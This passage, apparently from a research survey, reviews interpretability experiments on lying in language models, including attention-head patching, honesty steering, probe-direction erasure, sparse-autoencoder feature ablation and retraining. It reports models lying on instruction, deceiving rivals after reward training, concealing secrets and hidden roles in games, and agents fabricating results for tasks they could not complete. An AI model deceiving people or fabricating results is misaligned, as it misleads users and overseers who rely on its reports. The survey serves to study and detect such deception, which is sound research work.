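Where there was a juncture, the researchers replaced the outputs of selected heads during the deceptive sentence with outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. This method substitutes the heads' outputs rather than erasing them. The researchers chose the heads using only the card game, taking the smallest set that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average per-token probability. The sets ranged from 8 heads in a Llama model (0.8% of the total) to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). The average probability fell by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games, depending on the model,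 and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four situations. Replacing the same number of random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

The transfer from a card game to car sales is impressive, but the measure only captures the probability of specific wording. Halving the average per-token probability of a 15-token sentence makes that exact sentence about 33,000 times less likely, and the model might still bluff in other words. Feeding in activations from a different sentence could also make the original wording less likely, whatever either sentence was about. Merrill and Srivastava partly controlled for this by substituting activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, which had a weaker effect. A closer control would use a different deceptive continuation of the same reasoning.

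They also tested behaviour directly by adding the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while it wrote its next 50 tokens. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, averaged over ten starting points in each situation. The effect was much smaller than the patching results might suggest, but the intervention was deliberately brief and the model could return to deception afterwards.

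The intervention acts on reasoning that comes before the move, so it may affect planning a deception as well as carrying it out. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but one could do so by asking the altered model how *another* player should bluff. There is also a problem with the labels in a maze game, where any advice that departs from the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is an honest mistake.

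### Steering towards honesty

Steering leaves the deception representation in place and pushes against it. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, the researchers collected 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a truthful statement and the other for a false one. They found the main direction in which the activations differed and added it at layers 10 to 15, pointed towards honesty. This raised the share of honest answers Llama-3.1-8B gave when told to lie from 20% to 60%. An equal push in the opposite direction reduced the share to zero.

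The cost to general ability seems small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects, accuracy changed as follows:

| Steering | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half strength, towards lying | 0.571 |
| None | 0.613 |
| Half strength, towards honesty | 0.594 |
| Full strength, towards honesty | 0.597 |

The researchers suggest from these scores that lying may share some neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. This is a reasonable guess, since a liar has to imagine something untrue, but MMLU doesn't measure that kind of thinking, and a drop of 1.6 percentage points could have many causes. A better test would be to ask the steered model to continue a story in which Sydney is Australia's capital, or to work out what would change if it were. The scores also apply only to steering, so they don't show what a model loses when the 12 heads are removed.

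Steering also affected deception that served a goal. The researchers had a model sell a product with known flaws over three rounds of conversation and scored it on honesty and sales. Steering it towards honesty generally lowered its sales score, but by less than instructing it to adopt a more honest personality did.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried steering agents that deceive without being told to. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete properly, for instance because a download tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent could admit this or fabricate a result. A detector trained on activations from before the first step that revealed which it would do separated future honest runs from future deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.894. When the detector was trained and tested without the last seven steps before that point, the AUROC was 0.904.

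When the detector flagged a run, Li and colleagues steered every layer towards the average honest run. Of the deceptive runs they selected, 56.0% then ended honestly. Steering's contribution to this result depends on how many of those runs would have ended honestly if repeated without it. It also matters whether the steered agent starts reporting failure on tasks it *can* complete, because a model that always reported failure would appear perfectly honest on this test.

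### Removing a probe's direction or a false word

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested whether removing a probe's direction affects the answers of Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they wrote a question that assumed a falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, Minerva went along with only one to four, depending on the wording.

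Across all the wordings, they found 25 wrong answers in which the correct name was still readable inside the model. They checked this with a *Jacobian lens*, which is similar to the logit lens but also accounts for how later layers change an activation. In each case, they then removed one direction from the activations at every token in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
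|---|---|---|
| The false word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| The correct word | 0 | 12 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| A probe for false premises | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers in the false-word and random conditions without knowing which condition each answer came from. Removing the false word also made three answers worse.

Davide and Collovà had trained the probe on 640 prompts about other facts, and at layer 10 it distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. They correctly conclude that being able to decode a concept doesn't mean being able to control what the model says about it. Earlier work on amnesic probing had suggested the same. But they removed the probe's direction in layers where its accuracy was only about 61%, against 50% for guessing. Removing it around layer 10 might have had a larger effect. They also don't report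 refitting a probe after this removal, so the truth of the premise may have remained readable along other directions.

The intervention that worked is closer to banning a word than to erasing a concept. When Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the *correct* name from 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 of the answers. One reply kept the sentence but lost the name, beginning: "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". A useful comparison would be to bar the model from outputting the false word and count how many of the 25 answers recover. If that number were also about 11, intervening on the model's internals would have gained the researchers little.

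This method also requires knowing the falsehood in advance and computing a new direction for each one. Minerva wasn't lying, because the falsehood came from the user. The experiment is still relevant to lying because it shows that a model can repeat something false while the correct answer is readily available, which is also the situation of a model instructed to say "Sydney".

### When a truth probe reads backwards

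Failed probes can also mislead. When a truth probe stops working on a model trained to deceive, the truth may still be in the model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why. In this experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. After training, Gemma-2-9B gave every rival the wrong value.

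Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret value from conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. It scored an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The explanation lies in the labels. Let t be the true value and a the answer that the game calls for. With allies a = t, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either one. With rivals a = 1 − t. If the probe is reading the answer, it will rank the rival conversations in exactly the wrong order, and in general

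AUROC for truth = 1 − AUROC for the answer

A score of 0.006 therefore means that the information about what is true is almost perfectly intact but reversed. If the model had lost that information, the score would be near 0.5. Researchers who fit an eraser only on honest conversations can make the same mistake, thinking they are erasing what is true when they are erasing what the model is about to say.

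The perfect score may partly reflect the amount of training data, because the probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples. The probe may also be reading a leftover copy of the prompt, which states the secret value. Jayabahu tested this second possibility with prompts in which the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a version of Gemma that was merely told to deceive, the value was unreadable up to layer 16 and perfectly readable from layer 24, so the probe was reading more than a copy of the prompt. However, that model deceived rivals only about half the time.

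### An erasure that almost worked

Jayabahu also tried to remove the secret value from the reward-trained Gemma, and checked each removal by fitting a new probe. Only about one in twenty probes trained on shuffled labels scored above roughly 0.58 at layer 32, so the new probe should score below that if the erasure there succeeded.

| Directions removed by INLP | New probe's score, layer 24 | New probe's score, layer 32 |
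|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

Gemma's behaviour hardly changed in any of these conditions. But in the refit check, no removal brought the new probe's score below the level set by shuffled labels, so Jayabahu does not conclude that the model can answer without the secret value.

At layer 32, the scores for two, four and eight directions are only 0.015 to 0.027 above that level, so a linear probe could recover very little of the value. Chance alone would rarely produce scores this high, though, so some trace of the value probably remained.

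More basically, the result can't settle whether *lying* depends on the secret value, because Jayabahu measured behaviour after erasure only in conversations with allies, where Gemma tells the truth. It kept telling the truth at least 99.8% of the time. The most useful missing measurement is how often it would still deceive rivals after erasure.

Jayabahu tested steering in conversations with rivals by pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the direction that correctly identifies truth. Pushes of up to 8.6% of an activation's typical size made none of 1,000 answers truthful, and pushes of up to 1.35 times the typical size made at most two truthful.

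In the Gemma model that was merely told to deceive, pushing along the misleading probe's direction changed the answers more than pushing along the direction that tracks truth correctly. At layer 32, when the secret value was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the misleading probe's direction and from 37% to 52% with the other. When the value was 0, the model gave no truthful answers, except that the strongest reverse push along the misleading probe's direction made 11% of them truthful. Pushing along this direction therefore seems to make the model more likely to answer "1", or "0" when reversed, whether or not that answer is true.

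Replacing the whole activation had a much larger effect. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu copied the activation from a conversation with an ally into the matching conversation with a rival. Models that had always deceived rivals then changed their answer at least 95% of the time. Something in the activation clearly controls the lie, but the activation contains the user's identity, the secret value and the planned answer, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

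### Why a few heads can control lying while many directions reveal it

Switching off 12 attention heads may be a far larger edit than removing 100 directions with 100 rounds of INLP. Each head in Llama-3.1-8B can write to 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so 12 heads can write to as many as 1,536 of its 4,096 dimensions.

The two kinds of experiment also ask different questions. A probe can use anything that accompanies a lie, while a head matters only if the lie depends on it. Suppose m is 1 when the order to lie reaches the last token and 0 otherwise, and the model's preference for the true answer over the false one is

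s = 2 − 5m

With the order in place, s is −3 and the model lies. Suppose later layers also copy m into 100 other coordinates, some noisier than others. A probe can detect the order from any of these copies, and INLP may need many rounds to remove them all, but removing them doesn't change s. Switching off the heads that deliver m removes all 100 copies and also changes s to 2, so the model tells the truth.

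Llama's route through the formatting tokens looks like this kind of bottleneck. Blocking a bottleneck can stop a model from lying without removing its idea of deception, which is not stored there. The searches were also designed to find small sets of heads that disrupt lying, so they don't show that the remaining heads are uninvolved.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the evidence for many directions and the evidence for few heads come from different models and definitions of deception. Researchers could test it in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off the 12 heads and training a new probe to detect the order to lie. If the probe fails at the last token, the heads were the main source of the signal there. If it succeeds while the model says "Canberra", the model still represents the order but no longer acts on it. Yang and colleagues saw something similar without any intervention when Llama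 was told to lie but answered truthfully. Testing the altered model on the stories about Mia and Tom would then show whether it had lost anything besides the ability to follow an order to lie.

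## What switching off sparse-autoencoder features does to lying

Attention heads carry many kinds of information, so researchers who switch them off to stop a model from lying can't be sure what else they have removed. Sparse autoencoders seem to allow more precise edits. If one feature represented deception, researchers could turn it off and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Experiments so far have produced seemingly contradictory results, in large part because researchers differed in how they chose the features, how strongly they adjusted them and what they counted as deception. Adjusting more than 100 features with deception-related labels didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game, while suppressing ten features made Qwen3-4B reveal every word it had kept secret.

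### How feature ablation works

An SAE approximates an activation h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Any strength below a threshold is set to zero. Written out in full,

h = Σ f_i d_i + c + e

where f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, c is a constant, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the dictionary fails to capture. To ablate a set of features, researchers subtract what those features contribute,

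h' = h − Σ f_i d_i

with the sum running only over the chosen set. The later layers then continue from h'. Everything else stays in place, including e.

Ablating a feature differs from projecting out its direction because f_i is not the same as h's position along d_i. Suppose one feature responds to orders to answer wrongly. Its direction is the first coordinate axis, and its strength equals the first coordinate when that is above 2 and is zero otherwise. The first coordinate is 3 on one lying prompt, 1 on another, and 0 on every honest prompt. Ablation changes the 3 to 0 but leaves the 1 unchanged, because the feature is inactive on that prompt. The lying prompts now average 0.5 and the honest ones 0, so by the LEACE theorem the order to lie is still linearly readable. Mean projection would have removed it completely.

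Training an SAE does not force class averages to be equal, so ablating its features does not guarantee linear guardedness. However, ablation changes only the tokens on which a feature is active, and researchers can use the feature's label to identify what they are removing. Both advantages depend on the quality of the SAE's dictionary.

### What the dictionary misses or mixes together

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the SAE missed most of the signal used by a published probe, which separates correct computer code from code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. On Qwen3-8B's activations, the probe's margin was 3.84. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this and the error term e for the other 2.84, or 74%, so no feature ablation could have erased most of the signal the probe used. Removing the 50 features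 that best reproduced the probe's score changed 32.7% of its classifications on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the real ones.

Other SAEs do better. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes trained on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes trained on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. The training data contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the test data contained other kinds of lies. In a game where the model had to convince the user of something false, the standard linear probe's AUROC was 0.67 with either activations or features. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, the scores were 0.35 for activations and 0.31 for features, so both probes tended to rank lies below honest answers.

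The signal was present despite these low scores. Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on each kind of lie, using activations recorded after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive. Scores then ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, with almost no difference between activations and SAE features. The SAE had kept most of the readable signal, but a probe that worked for one kind of lie could fail on another. In another test, on a Mistral model, they trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, and no single type gave the best results everywhere. A feature that tracks invented facts might therefore have little effect when a model hides what it knows.

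Researchers could remove e by replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, but they would also lose anything useful in e. While preparing to test repeated ablation with retraining, Kapelko tried SAEs on the full residual stream of the small model DistilGPT-2. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose so much that Kapelko switched to two feed-forward layers.

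One feature can also serve several concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) listed the 80 most active coordinates in Gemma-2-2B for each of four parts of speech. About 38% were common to all four. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, the overlap was lower but still 18%.

They then tried to remove concepts such as emotions and news topics while preserving the others. Setting a concept's features to zero was more selective than setting raw coordinates to zero in only 19 of 40 comparisons. A gentler method multiplies each feature's strength by 1 − π, where π is the probability that a strength of that size came from the unwanted concept. If π is 0.8, the feature keeps a fifth of its strength. With this method, SAE features beat raw coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. None of the concepts was deception, but the result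 suggests that zeroing a feature may be less precise than it sounds.

### Removing truth features from Gemma

The most careful test of feature ablation on lying uses a task from Long and colleagues, who gave models a factual statement and asked for a one-word verdict, "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, another told it to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, and a neutral prompt did neither.

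Models varied widely in how well they followed the instruction to lie. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B judged 98% and 16% correctly, but under the deceptive prompt it still judged 44% of negated statements correctly, such as "The city is *not* in this country." Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction and judged 92% of simple statements correctly under the deceptive prompt.

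Long and colleagues compared the average strength of every SAE feature under the different prompts. In Llama, feature strengths differed sharply between the honest and deceptive prompts around layers 10 to 15, and less between the honest and neutral prompts. The researchers suggest that the features that changed most form a compact "honesty subspace". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the prompts contain different words, and a feature that responds to "dishonest" would change whether or not the model used it to choose an answer.

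Tiwari and colleagues tested whether such features affect the answer. They used Gemma-2-9B under the deceptive prompt and edited layer 20 at the last token before the verdict. Their probe direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, so it is a truth direction, not a deception direction. They ranked all 16,384 features in two ways:

- *Alignment with the probe* is the size of w · d_i, where w is the probe's direction.
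- *Influence on the answer* is how much a small change in the feature's strength would change the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and only 22 of their top 200. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features that ranked highly on both lists ("shared features"). They compared the effect with ablating equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe, and with ablating random sets.

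Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing probe-only features moved the probe's own score by 24%, while removing shared ones moved it by only 5%. A feature can therefore strongly affect a lie detector's score while having little effect on the model's answers.

The size of the gap is less certain. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The random control is also weak, because nearly all features are inactive on any given token, so removing them changes nothing. A better control would be random features that are active on the same prompts and contribute about as much to the activation as the chosen features.

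### The flips were not a return to honesty

Removing features from a model that has been told to lie can change its answers without making it more truthful. In this experiment, removing the 16 shared features made the model less truthful. Its accuracy on 800 statements fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, a net loss of about 58 correct answers. The model changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Of these 90 changed answers, about 74 must have gone from correct to wrong and 16 from wrong to correct.

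The prompt instructed Gemma to give wrong answers, so the edit made it better at lying as instructed. Given a true statement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the intact model might still answer "True", while the edited model would answer "False". Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

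The intact model also answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could flip to "False" than to "True". Of the "True" answers, 12% flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. An asymmetry remains, but it is much smaller than in the raw counts of 86 to 4. The tendency to answer "True" also raises doubts about how much of the original behaviour was lying, since a model that says "True" to nearly everything will misjudge false statements without tracking which ones are false.

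The effect also varied by subject. In a balanced sample, the same edit flipped 24% of verdicts on Spanish–English translations and none of the verdicts on which class an animal belongs to.

### Why probe weights are a poor guide

A feature contributes f_i(w · d_i) to the probe's score. Ranking features by w · d_i alone ignores whether they are active. If one feature has an alignment of 0.9 but a strength of 0, it contributes nothing, while another with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 10 contributes 3. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a selection method that takes both numbers into account. With 16 features in every set, averaged over five runs, the results were:

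| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most influential by the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Projecting out the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than switching off the best set of 16 features. The probe direction therefore did affect behaviour, but using the probe's weights to pick out the important features did not work, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge.

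Removing more features didn't always flip more answers. The share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last 30 pushed the verdict the other way. Unlike LEACE, feature ablation can partly cancel its own effect, so researchers who test only one set size could draw the wrong conclusion.

Every edited model still answered "True" or "False", which Tiwari and colleagues treat as a sign that the edit didn't damage it. This is weak evidence, because a model could still give those answers after losing the ability to do arithmetic or write a sentence. It is more reassuring that removing the 16 shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average and changed next-token probabilities only slightly. But the researchers tested one layer of one model and didn't refit a probe after the ablation, so it is unclear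 how much information about truth remained.

### Deception labels in a game of hidden roles

An early success made labelled features look promising. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published online in 2024) describes a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten something on request, which a transformer can't do. When Anthropic researchers fixed a feature for openness and honesty at a chosen strength, the model replied accurately. This was a single example, and the researchers turned up a feature for honesty instead of removing one for deception. The model may also have been mistaken about its own abilities, in which case its first reply wasn't a lie.

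In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case by adapting the party game *Secret Hitler*, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model reads an invented record of five rounds and the start of a sixth, and learns that it is the leader. Other players then demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although each had only 2 to 30 trials.

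For the feature experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game about snails and slugs, to avoid politics. The company Goodfire had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one of the model's intermediate layers and let users adjust each feature from −1 to +1. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for features with labels related to deception, lying, scheming, identity and concealment, and adjusted more than 100 features.

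Llama kept lying that it was a snail with the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. Adjusting features did work in another case, where turning down "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

There were a few exceptions. Turning down three features together sometimes prevented lying but made the model much less coherent. Turning up a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced confessions that read like public apologies. Changing features related to identity often reduced the output to fragments such as "I am" and "Who is". DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features behind strategic lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that turning them off disrupts both. If so, some of the interventions that produced incoherent output may have succeeded in removing the lying, but the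 incoherence made this impossible to recognise.

When the smaller Gemma models' dictionary processed examples of lying, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" mostly stayed at zero. Only one feature, related to secrecy, was reliably active.

Misleading labels are a likely cause. A language model typically writes them after seeing passages that strongly activate the feature, so a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may track the topic of deception rather than the intent to deceive. It may respond to stories about betrayal but not to a speech in which a slug claims to be a snail, because the speech doesn't mention deception.

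This also makes the banana comparison less informative than it looks. The comparison shows that a topic feature can control talk about its topic. The matching test would be to ask Llama about a swindler and check whether turning down the deception features stops it from talking about fraud. If it did, the features would match their labels, and it would be no surprise that turning them down doesn't prevent a lie.

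DeLeeuw and colleagues report no rates of lying for the steering trials and describe their findings as preliminary. Their evidence is enough to show that turning down a feature with a relevant label is an unreliable way to stop a lie. The SAE may still have features that matter for lying, because they mostly relied on the labels to choose which features to examine.

A separate experiment examined unlabelled features in 149 prompts that gave a model an incentive to trade shares on inside information. The features separated prompts where the model made the trade from prompts where it refused. But going by the labels in a smaller model, the features that separated them best concerned "securities market regulation", "trade execution code patterns" and similar subjects. Making an illegal trade is also not the same as lying about it, so the result may reflect trading more than deception.

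### The same features on ordinary questions

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used the same model and Goodfire SAE but got a result that seems to conflict with the game. One part of their work used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They chose six features related to deception and role-play, including the "tactical deception" feature that had failed in the game, and adjusted two to four of them together in each trial. The truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. It was higher with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 question categories that allowed a comparison.

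The result is hard to interpret because the main text gives no score for the model without steering. If that score was 0.30, turning the features down made the model more truthful. If it was 0.44, turning them down did nothing and the whole difference came from turning them up. The second possibility would be consistent with DeLeeuw and colleagues, who turned features down and saw no improvement.

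TruthfulQA also doesn't distinguish lies from myths that the model learned in training. Turning up features for deception and role-play could make the model adopt a character who believes false things, or simply make its answers worse. A useful control would turn up equally strong features unrelated to deception and check whether truthfulness falls as much.

The strength of the edit isn't entirely clear either. DeLeeuw and colleagues say a setting of −1 suppresses a feature completely, whereas Berg and colleagues say the interface adds a scaled copy of the feature. Under the second description, −1 could leave part of a strong feature in place or push a weak one well below zero. Goodfire has deprecated the interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. But the company released the dictionary in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B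 and Llama 3.1 8B*, so researchers can still repeat both experiments and set the feature strengths exactly.

### Making a model give up a secret

The clearest apparent success comes from *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but an SAE is trained to reproduce the activation it receives, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Because a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features connected by their estimated effects on each other and on the answer.

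In each of 100 prompts, Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it that the string had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a response as honest if it gave the string and as deceptive if it didn't.

To find features, they started from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "confidential" and followed the graph towards the output, noting any feature that seemed to involve secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature only if steering it turned a concealing response into a revealing one, or the reverse. The resulting list has 112 entries, though a few features appear more than once under different names. They then took the ten features that occurred in the most prompts and steered them together.

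Turning these ten down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously concealed it. But this was not ablation. They subtracted five times each feature's strength,

x − 5x = −4x

so a feature with a strength of 2 went to −8. Ablation would have set it to 0. Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so −8 is a value that the later layers would not have met during training.

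Turning up the same ten features made the model conceal the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, as expected, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had concealed it. This gives good reason to suspect that steering this hard has side effects. The scoring only checks for the secret string, so a confused model that copied its prompt would count as honest.

Two features stood out in the graph, one labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and the other "Obscuring information". Turning down this pair also ended all concealment, while turning down the 28 possible pairs among the other eight features ended it 45.8% of the time on average. The pair does seem special, but it would beat all 28 control pairs by chance about once in 29 tries, so this comparison alone can't support the reported p-value of less than 0.001. Lim and colleagues had also already selected the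 control features because steering them worked. Steering unrelated features equally hard would be more informative.

Selecting features this way guarantees some success. It is a sensible way to find useful controls, but it can't show that deception in general depends on a few features, because the list excludes features that failed.

The task is also a problem because Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding information when the user has asked for it to be withheld. A model can do this by replying "I can't tell you that", without trying to make anyone believe something false. The feature labels fit secret-keeping, since nearly all of the 112 concern secrets, hiding, privacy, disclosure or negation, and only two contain the word "deception". Reversing these features may have stopped the model from following the instruction to keep the word hidden, much as switching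 off attention heads may have stopped Llama from following an order to lie.

### Zeroing a feature and reversing it

A student poster compares the two edits more directly, in the same model. In *Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models*, Azmain gave Qwen3-4B invented facts and told it to answer questions about them either "correctly" or "incorrectly", with no other difference between the prompts. Ten transcoder features appeared in all seven attribution graphs for the "incorrectly" prompts and in none of the graphs for the "correctly" prompts.

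Setting any one of these ten features to zero didn't restore the true answer, and neither did zeroing three of them with labels related to correctness. Suppressing those three strengthened the false answer, which Azmain takes as a sign that they counteract the order to lie. This resembles the result in Gemma, where removing features that carried evidence of truth made the model more likely to follow the same kind of order. Alternatively, the three features may just respond to the word "incorrectly".

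Multiplying the strengths of all ten features by −2 restored the true answer. Azmain describes a sudden switch at this point, which suggests that milder settings failed. The poster doesn't report the result of setting all ten to zero, which is the result most relevant to erasure.

A small calculation shows why reversing features can work when removing them doesn't. In the earlier bottleneck example, the model's preference for the true answer was

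s = 2 − 5m

where m is the strength of the order to lie. Suppose ten features each contribute 0.1 to m, so that the model lies when all ten are intact.

| Edit | m | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one feature to zero | 0.9 | −2.5 | False |
| Set three features to zero | 0.7 | −1.5 | False |
| Set all ten to zero | 0 | 2 | True |
| Multiply one feature by −4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | False |
| Multiply two features by −4 | 0 | 2 | True |

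Reversing two features can cancel the other eight, even though those eight still carry the instruction to lie. So if strongly steering two features ends concealment, that isn't evidence that the signal is stored in only two. The model may keep lying when researchers remove features one at a time because the features are redundant, so that result isn't evidence that they don't matter.

### Why the results disagree

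The experiments differ in so many ways that they barely test the same claim.

| Experiment | How the researchers chose the features | What the model had to do | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Alignment with a truth probe and influence on the answer | Give the wrong verdict on request | Set to zero | 13–27% of answers flipped, mostly to "False" |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Labels | Hide its role in a game | Dial at −1 or +1 | Lying continued, with rare exceptions |
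| Berg and colleagues | Labels | Answer questions that invite misconceptions | Dial near −0.5 or +0.5 | Truthfulness score of 0.44 or 0.20 |
| Lim and colleagues | Earlier steering had changed an answer | Keep a word secret on request | Reversed at four times normal strength | All secrets revealed |
| Azmain | Active only under orders to answer incorrectly | Give a wrong answer on request | Set to zero, or reversed at twice normal strength | Truth returned only after reversal |

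The way each study selected features probably explains the difference in results more than any other factor. Tiwari and colleagues found that, within one model and task, 16 features could flip from 1% to 18% of answers depending on the selection method. DeLeeuw and colleagues selected features by their labels, which are a less direct guide to behaviour than any method in that comparison except random choice. Lim and colleagues included only features that had succeeded at steering.

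The tasks also differ in where the model's reason to lie comes from. In one, the prompt explicitly tells the model to keep a word hidden, so features for "secret" and "hidden" are obvious targets. In the game, the model has to work out a reason to lie from its role, the rules and the other players' questions. It may do this through features for elections, loyalty or winning, whose labels are unrelated to deception. A single-layer SAE might also be too late in the network to interrupt the decision to lie, or too early to detect it.

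Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing Llama 3.3 70B in the snail game, with features chosen for their measured effect on the words "Snail" and "Slug" instead of for their labels. They could set the best features to zero, first one at a time and then in growing groups, and afterwards reverse them. If setting a group to zero makes the model admit to being a slug, and the group passes coherence checks, then the earlier failure came from choosing features by label. If only reversal works, the edit was overriding the lie instead of removing it. They would also need a version in which the model is a snail, to check that the edit doesn't just make it say "Slug" every time.

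### Abilities that nobody tested

At most, these experiments measure something close to enacting deception. Tiwari and colleagues and Azmain measured instructed falsehoods, DeLeeuw and colleagues a strategic lie, Lim and colleagues secrecy, and Berg and colleagues truthfulness. None of them asked an edited model to explain why someone lied, distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, or plan a trick for another person. Researchers use "SAE-based deception detection" to mean that a probe can detect the model's own lies, as in the tests by Moustafa and colleagues, not that the model can detect somebody else's.

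This omission may hide the most interesting result about labelled features. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal could have little effect on what the model says in a game but still matter when the model reads about Mia and the biscuit tin. Turning it down might leave the model lying as fluently as before but make it worse at explaining a lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues could have tested this, since they had more than 100 candidate features and a model capable of taking the test.

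The Gemma features would need a different test. Since they carry evidence that a statement is true, removing them might make the model equally unsure about Tom's honest mistake and his lie, because recognizing either one requires knowing when the museum really closes. A drop in lie detection would then reflect a loss of factual knowledge, which a few plain questions about closing times would reveal. If reversing the secrecy features made Qwen reveal its hidden word but left it able to explain why a spy would hide one, the edit would have changed how the model responds to a request for secrecy without removing its understanding of secrets.

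## Whether an erased concept returns when the model is trained again

A model can fail every test of a concept just after an erasure and still be able to relearn it quickly. Similarly, someone who can't recall a list of words may relearn it faster than a new list, so some trace of it must have remained. Researchers look for such traces in a language model by training it again. Self-repair happens while the weights stay fixed, but retraining changes them, so it can show whether the model still has what it needs to rebuild a concept after the current representation is gone.

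A network with two weights shows how part of an erased skill can survive. The network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. Suppose it has learned to double its input, with a = 2 and b = 1, and researchers erase this skill by setting b to zero, which leaves a at 2. A second network never learned to double its input and has a = 0.1 and b = 0. Both networks now output zero for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. A probe on the value between the two weights wouldn't distinguish them either, because x can be read from that value in both networks.

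Both networks are now trained to double their input, using the loss ½(abx − 2x)² and a learning rate η. At x = 1, the first step changes b by 2aη and therefore the output by 2a²η. This change is 8η for the erased network and 0.02η for the other, so the erased network initially learns 400 times faster because erasure left a unchanged.

### Ten cycles of removal and retraining

Kapelko applied this idea to deception in DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 truthful statements and 1,000 deceptive ones. Kapelko trained SAEs on the feed-forward activations in layers 2 and 3, then repeated four steps ten times:

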